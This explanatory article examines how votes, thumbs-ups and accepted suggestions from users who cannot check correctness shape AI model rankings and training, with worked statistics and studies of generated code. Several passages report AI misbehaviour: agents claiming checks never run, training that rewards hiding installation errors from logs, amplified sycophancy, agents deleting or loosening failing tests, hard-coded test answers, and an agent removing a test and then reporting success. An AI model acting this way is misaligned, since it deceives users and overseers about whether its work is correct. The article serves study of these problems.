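# How ratings from users who cannot check correctness shape AI models

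## What users rate, and what they are able to check

People who use AI models to write code or look things up also rate them, often without thinking of it as rating. They vote for one of two answers, press a thumbs-up button, accept a line of suggested code, or come back the next day. Companies total these signals across many users to rank models, decide which version to release, and train the next one. Users often give these ratings before anyone has checked whether the output is correct, and some couldn't check it if they tried. Others can and do, so it is unclear how well the totals measure correctness.

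For example, a user might ask two anonymous models for a script to remove duplicate rows from a customer list. Both scripts look as if they would work. The first is short and bare. The second has comments on every step and ends with a note that it handles all edge cases. But it compares customers by email address alone, so when two customers have both left that field blank, it treats them as duplicates and deletes one. The user skims both replies and votes for the second after twenty seconds.

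Code is correct if it does what the user asked, and a research answer is correct if its claims are true and its sources support them. Appearance is everything a user can judge without checking, including length, formatting, tone, confidence, the number of citations, and a claim of success. The user in the example judged appearance and gave a false approval, meaning they judged a wrong output to be right. If the tidy script had also been the correct one, the user would have voted correctly after the same twenty seconds. Ratings based on appearance can therefore still favour correct output, provided that outputs that look better also tend to be correct and users notice enough of the errors. The detection rate is the probability that a user notices an error when there is one.

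### Four user signals

A user signal is any trace of user judgement that someone adds up across people. The vote in the example is the most public kind. The largest collector of such votes is Arena, a free website that began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a student project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became a company called LMArena, which renamed itself Arena in January 2026. Anyone can vote, and Arena's *FAQ* lists enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users among the voters. It describes this mix as an advantage over relying on expert opinion alone.

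*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a site where users compare two models without knowing their names. The user types any prompt, and the site draws two models and shows their answers side by side. The user then votes for the better answer or keeps chatting until one model seems better. Users who are unsure can press "tie" or "both are bad". The site reveals the names only after the vote, and its ranking excludes votes from users who already knew them. The designers chose comparison over marks out of ten because they saw no way to get so many different people to grade by the same standard.

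Hiding the models' names prevents voters from favouring a brand, but it doesn't help them check the answers. Arena's *How It Works* tells voters to "decide which answer best fits your needs", and leaves the method to them. A careful voter can run both scripts on a file with blank fields before voting, while a hurried one can vote on how the answers look. Chiang and colleagues reported good agreement between the crowd's votes and those of expert raters, which is early evidence that careful votes, or votes on easy questions, have a substantial effect on the results.

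Chiang and colleagues worked with about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users in January 2024. By the end of June 2026, the site had more than 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and 10 million monthly visitors, according to its chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, in *$100M in eight months*. That is more than eight conversations for every vote, but this ratio doesn't show how reluctant users are to vote, because one of the site's modes doesn't offer voting.

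A thumbs-up or thumbs-down goes to the company that runs the assistant. The user has seen only one answer and usually rates it, if at all, soon after reading it. A user who asked for the duplicate-removing script would therefore rate it before it had run on data with a blank field. Users can also return after a failure and press thumbs-down, but only if they notice the failure and connect it with that answer.

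The makers of coding tools receive the suggestions that users accept. In older tools, the editor shows a few lines of proposed code and the programmer presses a key to keep them, having at most read them. In newer tools, the user approves a whole task. An agent, a model that works through many steps by itself, reports that it has finished, and the user looks over a summary, perhaps with the changed files and some test results, and accepts. Much of what the user sees is the agent's own account of its work. In October 2026 Arena compared 27 models across 90,000 agent sessions and found that even the strongest sometimes reported checks they had never performed. Arena now also ranks agents, using signals from these longer sessions.

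Usage share is the proportion of all use that goes to one model. Companies that sell models can count their own traffic, and intermediaries can compare traffic across several models. OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests on to many models, takes a 5% cut of what they spend and uses the traffic to decide where to send requests, according to Sacra's investor analysis *Arena owns model feedback loop*. Customers who stay or leave have had time to see some of the consequences of a model's answers. If a model's script deletes a real customer's record and somebody complains, the user may switch, so usage share can reflect failures that a quick vote could not. But people also switch over price or speed, and many use whatever their employer has bought, so it is hard to tell whether a change in share reflects correctness.

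### Goods the buyer cannot judge

Economists studied this problem long before language models existed. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, which a buyer can judge by inspection before paying, from experience goods, whose quality becomes clear only in use. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, gives clothes as an example of a search good and wine as an example of an experience good. Darby and Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973) added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using them.

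Repair work is the standard example. A driver whose car runs again knows that the fault is gone, but cannot tell whether the car needed a new engine or a turn of a screw. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes three things that can go wrong: the expert does too little, does more than the customer needed, or charges for work never done. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) applies the last problem to AI, arguing that companies selling access to language models have both the means and the incentive to exploit what customers cannot verify. A script that doesn't handle blank fields is closer to the first problem, because the customer needed thorough work and got simple work that passes for it.

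The comparison with mechanics is imperfect because a model's developer usually doesn't know whether a particular answer to a particular user was right. In the standard theory, the expert has diagnosed the problem, knows what the customer needs and may choose to cheat. Dulleck and Kerschbamer mention sellers who differ in their ability to diagnose, and sellers whose effort the customer cannot observe, but set both cases aside as less specific to these markets. Those sellers resemble AI assistants more closely. If customers reward bad work because they cannot tell it from good work, problems follow even when nobody intends to deceive them.

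Outputs of AI assistants fall at different points in the economists' scheme, and few sit wholly in one class:

- **A web page** is mostly a search good. The user opens it, clicks around and sees whether the menu works. Whether a blind visitor's screen reader can handle it, or whether it leaks form data, stays out of sight.
- **A data-cleaning script** is an experience good if it fails loudly, by crashing on next month's file. If it deletes rows without a message, it may remain a credence good for years.
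- **A security patch** is close to a pure credence good for most buyers. A good patch and a bad one both look like a quiet week. An attack can expose the bad one, but the absence of an attack proves little.
- **A literature review** is a mixture. A reader can look up any single citation before relying on it, at the price of some minutes each. Finding out that the review has missed the most important paper takes someone who already knows the field.

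According to the literature review, a buyer who is able to check a good may decide that checking isn't worth it, and the good then behaves like a credence good. An Arena voter often has little to lose from a wrong answer, while someone about to run the script on the company's only copy of its customer list has much more to lose and may test the script first.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer point out that a customer who can make the diagnosis may face no credence problem. They cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than a physician, or a member of a physician's family, to receive one of seven major operations. Some of that gap may come from differences in health or in willingness to have surgery, but its direction is what the theory predicts. Similarly, a database engineer could spot the email comparison at a glance, so for that voter the script is a search good.

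A user who votes after twenty seconds can judge only what is apparent on inspection, so the vote leaves out anything the user would have learned by using the product. A quick voter therefore scrutinizes an experience good no more than a credence good. Usage share can reflect what users learn later, though for a security patch even usage share may be measured too early.

### How signals select models

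A signal exerts selection pressure for a trait when it leads people to use or release models with that trait more often, or to train models more strongly toward it. It can do this in three ways, which differ in how much they change the model itself.

Users can switch to a different model based on a leaderboard or their own experience. Increasingly, software chooses for them. Arena sells a router called Max that picks a model for each request, and Sacra reports that the votes behind the leaderboard also train such products. These choices change which model handles their requests without altering any model, and disappointed users can correct a choice by switching again.

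Developers can use user ratings to choose which models to release. The 2024 policy of LMSYS, the research group that then ran Arena, allowed companies to test unreleased models under anonymous labels until they had enough votes for a stable rating. By its own count, Arena had run more than 300 such tests by April 2025. OpenAI tested GPT-5 there under the codename "summit", as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, and Google's image model Gemini 2.5 Flash Image first appeared as "Nano-Banana". Arena's *FAQ* describes companies as testing many variants to find the best. If one version writes plainer answers and another more polished ones, the votes can help decide which finished version the public sees.

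Ratings affect a model most deeply when they are used to train it. A developer can turn recorded preferences into a reward and adjust the model until it produces more of what people liked, including traits that no earlier version had to the same degree. Arena shares some of its feedback with developers for this kind of use. In October 2026 it also published its own training method, which combined 5 million votes on pictures with written criteria and lifted an existing image model, FLUX.2-dev, to second place on the live leaderboard for image generation. The result shows that votes can steer training. It is weaker evidence about code or research, because voters can see most of what they care about in a picture, which makes it about as close to a pure search good as AI output gets.

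It is harder to establish how much weight developers give to users' votes. In 2025 LMArena told its users that their preferences had already changed how labs train models and which models they release. LMArena sells evaluations to those labs, so it has reason to stress its influence, but the codenamed tests confirm that developers do want the votes.

### From votes to a score

Turning millions of comparisons into one ranking takes a formula. Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each model a single score. If model A has score *a* and model B has score *b*, then

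P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

where P is the probability that a voter prefers A, and e is the constant 2.718. In words, only the difference between the two scores matters. Equal scores mean an even chance, and the further A's score rises above B's, the closer A's chance comes to certainty. A computer searches for the set of scores under which the recorded votes would have been most probable. A tie enters the calculation as half a win and half a loss.

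For its published scores, Arena multiplies the raw scores by 400, adds 1,000, and uses powers of ten, so the formula for the higher model's chance of winning a vote becomes 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400)). A 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes, and a 10-point lead means winning just over 51%.

Rating gaps between models are often modest. In late 2023, two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 released three months apart were rated 1201 and 1152, which implies that the older one would win 57% of votes against the newer. Arena's operators were unsure how to interpret the difference, since the crowd of voters might have changed in the meantime or the two versions might have met different opponents. Weaker models sometimes win even when the gap is large. In the data that Chiang and colleagues published, GPT-4 Turbo, then the strongest of the models they compared,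 won 90% of its battles with the small open model Mistral 7B and lost the rest. Some of those losses may be due to careless votes, but a small model can also give the better answer to an easy question.

Arena attaches a confidence interval to each score, and since November 2025 it has also shown the best and worst rank each model could hold given all the models' intervals. The intervals shrink as votes come in, and they measure how precisely Arena has estimated its voters' preferences. In its basic form, the scoring formula uses only which two models met and how the vote went, so a vote from an engineer who ran both models' scripts on a file with blank fields counts as much as one from a user who skimmed them for twenty seconds. Arena can add other features to the formula, and does so for style control, which corrects for the length and formatting of answers.

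## How undetected errors disappear from a ranking

An error that no voter notices cannot count against the model that made it. An example with two imaginary assistants shows how much this can distort a ranking.

Assistant A gets 70% of hard tasks right and assistant B gets 50%, and their results are independent. B's answers look better, so B wins 60% of the votes when users notice no difference in correctness. When exactly one of the two answers is wrong, users notice the error with probability d, the detection rate. If they notice it, they vote for the correct answer.

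On 35% of tasks only A is right (0.7 × 0.5), and on 15% only B is right (0.3 × 0.5). On the other half, both are right or both are wrong. Users therefore notice a difference on 0.5d of all tasks, and A gains 0.35d of all votes that way. Users cast the remaining votes on appearance, and A wins 40% of those:

A's win rate = 0.35d + 0.40 × (1 − 0.5d) = 0.40 + 0.15d

| Detection rate | A's win rate | A's lead in Arena points |
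|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0% | −70 |
| 0.1 | 41.5% | −60 |
| 0.5 | 47.5% | −17 |
| 2/3 | 50.0% | 0 |
| 0.9 | 53.5% | +24 |
| 1 | 55.0% | +35 |

The more accurate assistant ranks 60 points behind the other when users notice one error in ten, and 24 points ahead when they notice nine in ten. The order changes when they notice two thirds of errors.

That threshold is high because B has a large advantage in appearance. If the two looked equally good, A would lead at any detection rate above zero. If B won 52% of the votes that users cast on appearance, A would lead at any detection rate above 0.18. If B won 70% of those votes, A could at best tie, even with perfect detection, because half of the tasks have no difference in correctness to detect.

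Easy tasks make the ranking depend more on appearance. If half of all tasks are easy enough that both assistants get them right, A's win rate is only 0.40 + 0.075d, so A trails even when users notice every error. B's wins on those tasks may be fair, since the clearer of two correct answers is more useful. The ranking misleads only people who take it as a measure of which assistant is right more often.

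The same formula applies when experts and other users both vote, because only the average detection rate matters. If experts notice 90% of errors and everyone else notices 10%, experts must cast about 71% of the votes for A to lead, unless the site gives their votes extra weight.

Real voters can also decline to choose. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) reports that 18.7% of arena votes are ties and 17.0% are "both are bad". If 18.7% of the votes on appearance were ties, each worth half a win, A would need a detection rate of about 0.58 instead of two thirds. Users reject both answers in about one comparison in six, which is evidence that they don't approve everything that looks finished. But these "both are bad" votes don't help to separate the two models.

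### Why more votes do not help

Suppose users detect 10% of errors. After 100 votes, a typical 95% confidence interval for A's win rate runs from about 32% to 51%, so A could still be ahead. After 10,000 votes, it runs from about 40.5% to 42.5%, so the ranking is now precise and rules out the possibility that A is better.

Collecting more votes reduces variance, the random scatter in the results, but not bias, the error that remains however many people vote. If users noticed every difference in correctness, A would win 55% of votes, so the bias here is 13.5 percentage points. Fourteen votes from users with perfect detection would, on average, give a smaller squared error than a million votes from users who detect 10% of differences. Those fourteen votes would still put B ahead about a quarter of the time, so a small careful sample doesn't give a reliable ranking either, but adding careful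 votes would improve it.

Opinion polls have the same problem when the wrong mix of people responds. Meng, in *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)*, calculated that 2.3 million Americans' reports of whether they would vote for Donald Trump were only about as informative as a random sample of 400, because people's answers were very slightly correlated with whether they were in the data. Meng summarized the problem as "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compared two surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in India with official records. The larger survey, with typically 25,000 respondents, was off by 37% on average, and the smaller one, with 2,700, by 14%.

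The belief that large crowds are wise rests partly on a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it for a majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. If every voter has the same chance of being right, above one half, and voters err independently, then the majority is more likely to be right in a larger group, and its chance of being wrong approaches zero as the group grows.

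The example can meet the conditions of Condorcet's theorem. At a detection rate of 0.9, each vote has a 53.5% chance of going to A, the more accurate assistant, so a majority of 101 voters picks A about 76% of the time and a majority of 1,001 about 99%. At a detection rate of 0.1, each vote has only a 41.5% chance of going to A, so adding voters makes the majority less likely to pick A. A majority of 101 voters picks A about 4% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 almost never does.

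Votes may also not be independent. Secret voting stops people from influencing one another, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that their votes are still correlated if they share evidence or interpret it in the same way. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that this undermines Condorcet's model in perhaps every courtroom. If a witness lies convincingly, most jurors will make the same mistake, and a larger jury will be more likely to reach the wrong verdict. Arena's voters share less evidence than jurors do, because they write their own prompts and see different answers. But a model that formats all its answers neatly makes much the same impression on all of them.

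Even a close vote is hard to interpret. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the two answers are about equally good from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. Both produce votes near 50–50, and the Bradley-Terry model turns both into a small gap in score. Xing writes the log-odds of a vote, meaning the logarithm of the odds that one answer wins, as

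log-odds = η + β × Δ

where Δ is the difference in value that a voter would see after considering everything relevant, β is how much attention the voter gives to it, and η is the pull of anything else, such as formatting.

If voters pay the same attention to every comparison and share a taste for certain formatting, their votes fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. The resulting scores mix the value of an answer with its formatting, and testing how well the model fits the votes cannot detect this. Even without a shared taste for formatting, low attention increases the number of votes needed to tell which answer is better. That number is proportional to 1/β², where β measures attention, so halving attention quadruples it.

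### Choosing among many versions

Developers also use votes to choose between versions of one model, and this can strengthen whatever the votes favour. Suppose that each version has some level of appearance and some level of correctness, both in standard deviations from the average version, and that users score it as

S = appearance + d × correctness

A developer might test 27 versions of a model and release the one with the highest score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) counted that many private variants from Meta before the release of Llama 4. The best of 27 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about two standard deviations above the mean. If votes are weakly informed (d = 0.1) and appearance and correctness are uncorrelated, the winner is about 2 standard deviations better in appearance but only 0.2 better in correctness. With d = 0.9, the gains are about 1.5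 and 1.3.

The result changes if better-looking versions also tend to be more correct, or less. If r is the correlation between the two traits, then

expected gain in correctness ≈ 2 × (r + d) / √(1 + d² + 2rd)

Correctness falls whenever r is below −d. With d = 0.1 and r = −0.3, the winner is about 0.4 standard deviations less correct than the average version. With r = +0.5, it is about 1.1 standard deviations more correct, even though users still notice very little.

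The main reply to the worry about unchecked ratings is that a model that understands a task may also explain it more clearly. If so, voters who go by the explanation will tend to choose the right model.

The relevant correlation between clarity and correctness is the one among the versions being tested. Clear answers might usually be correct across all models, good and bad, but this need not hold among 27 versions of one model, which may have nearly the same ability and differ mainly in how they present their answers.

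Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved a more general result for choosing the best of N answers by a learned reward. Selection makes a trait more common if high-reward answers have it more often, and less common if they have it less often. The trait's frequency changes by exactly N times the covariance between the trait and U^(N−1), where U is an answer's rank by reward, scaled from 0 to 1. As N grows, the highest-scoring answers matter more, so a few false answers with exceptional scores can make errors more common after selection, even if correct answers score better on average.

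Shapira and colleagues tested this on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models, which predict how people would judge an answer. On roughly 30–40% of questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from more candidates made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

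When each version has few votes, luck also affects which one ranks highest. *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes submitting two identical copies of the model Aya-Vision-8B to Arena, where they scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Their confidence intervals overlapped widely, so a gap of that size is unsurprising. A developer who published only the higher score would be reporting some luck as quality. More votes fix this problem because luck averages out, but they don't correct for voters' preference for appearance.

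### When the model affects what users see

So far d has been a fixed property of users, but a model can also make its errors harder to notice. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when developers train a model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) but the people giving the feedback see only part of the model's work.

In their mathematical model, the rater forms a belief about what probably happened and judges the work accordingly. If the same events always look the same to the rater, standard RLHF learns to reward how good the work appears under that belief. The rater overestimates the work when it appears better than it is, and underestimates it when it appears worse. Lang and colleagues then define two ways in which a policy, meaning a way of behaving, can go wrong compared with a better one:

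- **Deceptive inflation** means that the policy causes more overestimation on average and appears better as a result.
- **Overjustification** means that the policy reduces underestimation, but does worse work. It spends too much on showing the rater what it has done.

Lang and colleagues proved that, in this setting, a policy favoured by RLHF must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both if it isn't truly the best and RLHF wouldn't favour the truly best policy. Neither definition requires an intention to deceive.

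Their example of deceptive inflation is an assistant that installs graphics drivers and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics cards. The rater sees only a log. The assistant can add a short command that suppresses error messages, so a failed installation doesn't appear in the log. When the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater can't tell whether the assistant skipped the installation or hid a failure. If the rater thinks hiding is unlikely, a log that doesn't mention CUDA looks better than one with an error message, and training favours the command that hides errors.

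Making raters more suspicious removes this incentive but can create another. In a second example, the assistant installs NumPy, a Python library, and the installation normally prints no message when it succeeds. A rater who doubts that silence means success will prefer a long log that proves it, even though they would rather not read one. The assistant then learns to print the log, a behavior called overjustification.

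Lang and colleagues also gave the training process a correct description of what the rater sees and believes, which restored the best behaviour in three of four test cases. This cannot always work. For example, a successful CUDA installation looks the same to the rater whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so the ratings don't show how much the rater would object to the suppression.

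These experiments used tiny environments and simulated raters, so they show what models can learn from the incentive but not how often real assistants learn it. The problem would disappear if raters knew exactly how the model behaves and reasoned perfectly about it. Lang and colleagues consider that unrealistic, but users who have learned to distrust a log that shows no errors would have some protection.

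### One score for voters who differ

A single score can also hide disagreement among voters. Suppose half of the voters in the two-assistant example are experts who notice 90% of errors, and the other half notice 10%. A is 24 points ahead among the experts and 60 behind among the others. The combined ranking puts A 17 points behind, which doesn't match either group's ratings.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects ratings but is missing from the formula used to model them, such as the rater's identity. The paper proves that if every pair of options is equally likely to be compared, fitting one Bradley-Terry score per option ranks the options by their average chance of beating the others. This ranking is equivalent to the Borda count, an old voting rule.

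Ranking models by average win rate can put a model first even though it loses to another model head to head. Suppose X beats Y in 51% of votes and Z in 52%, while Y beats Z in 70%. Y's average win rate is 59.5% and X's is 51.5%, so Y ranks first. Xing gives a similar case in which every majority chooses the better model and the ranking is still wrong. The ranking can go wrong in this way when voters easily see Y's advantage over Z but have trouble seeing X's advantages over both.

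The Borda count also doesn't account for how much is at stake in each vote. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant for college applicants. Most of its users have high incomes and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training removes information that a minority badly needs.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that the ranking matches the average benefit to users if raters' opinions scatter around the average in the same way for every option. Hidden errors probably break this condition, because raters who notice an error will think much less of the answer than those who don't, while raters would disagree less about a sound answer. When the condition fails, no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone.

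Two groups of voters with very different preferences can even produce identical rankings. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) describes two populations choosing among six models, *a* to *f*. In the first, 60% of users rank the models in alphabetical order and 40% in reverse. In the second, users have ten different orders of preference, but every user's favourite is *a*, *b* or *c*. Both populations produce the same pairwise results, so the Bradley-Terry model ranks *a*, *b* and *c* at the top for both. If users try only the top three, everyone in the second population will find their favourite, but 40% of the first will see only the three models they like least. If that 40% were the people who run the code before voting, the models that had passed their tests would be missing from the top three.

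Researchers can use Arena's votes to test how well one score per model works in practice. If model A usually beats B and B usually beats C, their scores determine how often A should beat C. This rule follows from the choice axiom that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce set out in 1959. Critics have long expected the rule to fail for nearly identical options, because people compare them on the few details that differ.

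*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested the rule on 1.8 million Arena votes from April 2023 to August 2024. When voters compared two versions of the same model, the log-odds of the higher-scoring version winning were 1.37 times what the scores implied, so a predicted win rate of 70% would become 76%. For models of different sizes from the same generation, the factor was 1.26. For example, the large version of Llama 3 beat the small one in 64.7% of decisive votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. A smaller set of votes from 2025 pointed the same way, but less strongly.

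The failure barely affects the overall ranking. About 89% of the votes compared unrelated models, and correcting for family relationships moved no model by more than 8 points. The scores are less reliable for comparing a new version of a model with the old one, which is the comparison a developer needs before a release.

Similar wording predicted decisive votes better than similar meaning did, which suggests that voters respond to differences they can easily see. But Bakshi and colleagues had only 17 pairs of versions and couldn't separate the effect of similar answers from differences among voters. They also didn't measure correctness, so a decisive win for a new version could reflect a repaired bug or a tidier layout. In their simulations, about 260 direct votes between two versions were enough to estimate the win rate to within 3 percentage points. Votes comparing the versions with other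 models left an error of about 2.5 points, however many votes there were.

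## Hidden bugs: how well users judge generated code

The detection rate has so far been a number to vary in an example. For code, it depends on whether a fault shows while the user is looking, and on whether the user then notices it:

detection rate = P(fault shows) × P(user notices it, if it shows)

The tidy script for removing duplicate customers illustrates how small the first probability can be. In Python, a common programming language, its main part might look like this:

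```python
seen = set()
kept = []
for customer in customers:
    email = customer["email"].strip().lower()  # ignore spaces and capitals
    if email not in seen:                      # keep each customer once
        seen.add(email)
        kept.append(customer)
```

The script handles stray spaces and capital letters, which makes it look careful, but it treats blank email fields as the same address, so it keeps only the first customer without an email.

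Suppose that 1% of customers left the field blank, and that the user tries the script on 20 customers picked at random. The fault shows only if at least two of the 20 have a blank field, and the probability of that is

1 − 0.99^20 − 20 × 0.01 × 0.99^19 ≈ 0.017

or about one trial in 60. On the full list of 10,000 customers, 100 of them without an email, the script deletes 99 people. A trial on 200 customers would trigger the fault about 60% of the time, but the user would then have to spot a few missing names in the output of a script that is supposed to remove names. Someone who thinks of the blank field can invent two such customers and find the fault in a minute. Knowing what to try helps more than a longer trial does.

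### Faults that a quick trial misses

The script loses data without a message, and only on an input the user is unlikely to try. Programmers usually guard against rare inputs with automated tests, which run the code on prepared examples and compare the results with the right answers. But tests miss whatever their writers didn't think of. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks, from programs that read a common data format to the core of an operating system. The agents could see one set of tests, while a hidden set imitated real use. Every leading model did about as well as possible on the visible tests but consistently failed some of the hidden ones. Many of the faults were subtle, but one program was a 2,900-line table that stored the answers to the test cases, so a user who ran the visible tests would have found nothing wrong.

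Security holes are even harder to find by trying a program, because they matter when someone misuses it. For example, a login page might paste whatever the visitor types into a database command. The page works for ordinary names, but a visitor who types database code instead may be able to read other people's records. A safe version looks and behaves the same for honest visitors, so a user can tell which version they have only by attacking the page or knowing what to look for in the code.

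An agent that cannot make a test pass can also delete the test or loosen it until it accepts a wrong result, and the next run then shows no failures. A change to the test files is not a reliable warning sign, because agents also change those files for good reasons. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents, which edited test files in 445 of 504 steps because the tasks asked for new tests. To catch a weakened test among the new ones, the user would have to compare the old and new versions of the files line by line.

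Code that does everything the user asked may still be hard to maintain, which becomes a problem when somebody has to change it and cannot work out how it fits together. *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) describes a study of open-source projects that adopted an AI coding agent. Development sped up at first, but the code became more complex and stayed that way. It also drew more warnings from automatic checkers, and these problems were associated with slower development later. A user who votes on the day the code arrives cannot know any of this, although an experienced programmer may recognise tangled code on sight.

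### Early experiments with programmers

Before agents became common, researchers tested how well programmers judged what chatbots and code completion tools gave them. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh et al., 2024) found incorrect information in 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. Twelve programmers also compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones. They preferred ChatGPT's 35% of the time, partly because its answers were thorough and well written, and they overlooked its misinformation 39% of the time.

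These programmers therefore chose the human answer in most comparisons and noticed about 61% of the misinformation. In the example of the two assistants, the more accurate one needed a detection rate of two thirds to match the other. Twelve people are too few to show whether programmers in general detect more or less than that. The participants also knew they were in a study of answer quality, which probably made them more careful than they would be at work.

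In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) gave 47 people security-related programming tasks, such as encrypting text or storing data safely in a database. Thirty-three could use an assistant built on Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, and 14 worked without one. Those with the assistant wrote significantly less secure code overall, yet were more likely to believe their code was secure. Participants who trusted the assistant less and put more work into their requests had fewer security holes in their code.

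Perry and colleagues measured the finished code, so their result reflects both the quality of the assistant's suggestions and how carefully people used them. The models in both studies also date from 2022 and 2023 and made far more mistakes than current ones do, so the error rates are out of date. Users may still be overconfident, because a security hole that nobody tries to exploit is still as hard to see, and users who meet fewer errors have less reason to look for them.

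### Voting after running the code

Chatbot Arena originally showed voters only the text of a program, and many people cannot tell from the text whether a program works. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) extended the site so that voters could run both programs before choosing. Each program ran in an isolated environment and produced a result such as a web page, a game or a chart. Voters could click through the result, edit the code and run it again. The site showed neither result until both programs had finished, so that voters wouldn't prefer a model just because it was faster. Voters then chose using the same four buttons as on Chatbot Arena.

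In one example, a user asked two models for a website with a picture gallery. Both wrote code that looked reasonable, and a reader would have had trouble choosing between them. When the programs ran, one produced a working grid of sharp pictures and the other did not, so people could see which was better without understanding the code.

Zhuo and colleagues advertised the site in open-source programming communities and recruited 15 volunteer experts. Over five months they collected 14,123 conversations from more than 500 internet addresses, covering ten models and ten programming languages. They ranked the models using only the 4,731 votes in which the user had exchanged at least two rounds of messages with the models and the code had run. OpenAI's o3-mini and o1-mini ranked highest, followed by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The order changed little when the researchers compared programs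 only within the same language or the same type of environment.

Two experienced programmers then judged the programs from 470 sessions again. One agreed with the original vote in 80.4% of cases and the other in 86.0%. If the voters had pressed one of the four buttons at random, each programmer would have agreed with them about 25% of the time, so the votes were clearly not noise.

The votes could still be wrong despite the high agreement. The two programmers had ten minutes per session and watched the same behaviour as the voters, so they could miss the same faults. If the better-looking program won each of 100 comparisons, but in 20 of them it had a serious fault that nobody triggered, the programmers could agree with every vote and 20 votes would still be wrong. An expert label is a judgement by someone qualified who had the time and tools to check, which here would require deliberately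 trying to break each program.

The agreement rates may also not apply to people who cannot program. People who hear about a website in an open-source community are more likely to write code than the average user of an AI assistant, and the volunteer experts certainly wrote code. Voters who cannot program might judge a picture gallery just as well, but they would know less about what else to try.

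Zhuo and colleagues also tested how much the running programs added to the code. They asked AI judges, which are language models that rate or compare the outputs of models, to predict how people had voted. The judges first saw only the conversation and code, and then also screenshots, plots or text output from the running programs:

| AI judge | Code only | With results of running it |
|---|---|---|
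| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.7% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 63.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.7% | 62.3% |
| InternVL3-78B | 57.3% | 46.8% |

Most judges improved when the code was run, although InternVL3-78B became much worse. On diagrams, Qwen2.5-VL-72B rose from 56.4% to 76.5%. Much of what people vote on evidently becomes visible when the code runs.

That could be correctness, appearance or both. A screenshot can show that a program crashed or that half of a diagram is missing, but it also shows the colours and layout. Running two programs should therefore help voters notice visible faults, but it should also give them more appearance to judge. This comparison used AI judges, so it doesn't measure how much running the code improved human voters' judgments.

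### Who checks before using the code

An arena that runs the code for its voters makes it easy to see what the code does. Elsewhere, users have to decide to check for themselves. This matters most in "vibe coding", where people describe the software they want, run what the model produces, and ask for changes until it seems to work. Fewer of these users read the code, and some couldn't understand it if they did.

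In early 2026, Fawzy and colleagues surveyed 162 people who work this way. A third were professional developers, a third were novices, and a third had no training in programming. The three groups held similar views about the quality of AI-generated code, and all recognised that it has weaknesses, but they responded to those weaknesses differently. About 45% of the professionals said they always check the code before using it, and the only people who said they never check had no training. When something broke, less experienced users were more likely to ask the model to fix it instead of looking for the cause themselves, and had more trouble understanding the code.

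Fawzy and colleagues call this a "perception–action gap", in which people at every level of experience know about the risk, but those with less experience are less able to act on it. If so, warning users that AI makes mistakes will do little to help them catch more errors, since they already know about the risk. Fawzy and colleagues cite earlier research in which untrained users often missed errors in AI-generated code even after an explicit warning.

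The survey relies on people's own descriptions of their habits, and someone who runs a program once and sees no error message may count that as checking. More than half of the professionals didn't claim to check every time. The groups also overlap. Of 96 people who classified their own experience twice, about four weeks apart, 25 gave a different answer the second time, mostly moving into or out of the middle group.

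Experienced professionals probably catch more bugs, because they can read the code and know which inputs tend to cause trouble. But the survey contained no bugs to find, so it could not measure how large the difference is. Fawzy and colleagues knew of no study that had directly measured how the gap between users' confidence and code quality varies with experience.

### When agents report success falsely

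A user who hands a whole task to an agent may read only its closing report. If the report omits a failed test, the user may wrongly approve the work. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, searched about 8,600 real coding sessions for reports that overstated what the agent had done. The sessions came from SWE-chat, a public collection, and from staff at Transluce, the AI research organisation where Zhang works.

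In one session, a user asked an agent to update a set of tests. The agent removed a test that kept failing and noted the removal in its reasoning. It then told the user "Integration Tests Converted", with a green tick, and listed 16 converted tests in the same file. That part of its report did not indicate that a test was missing.

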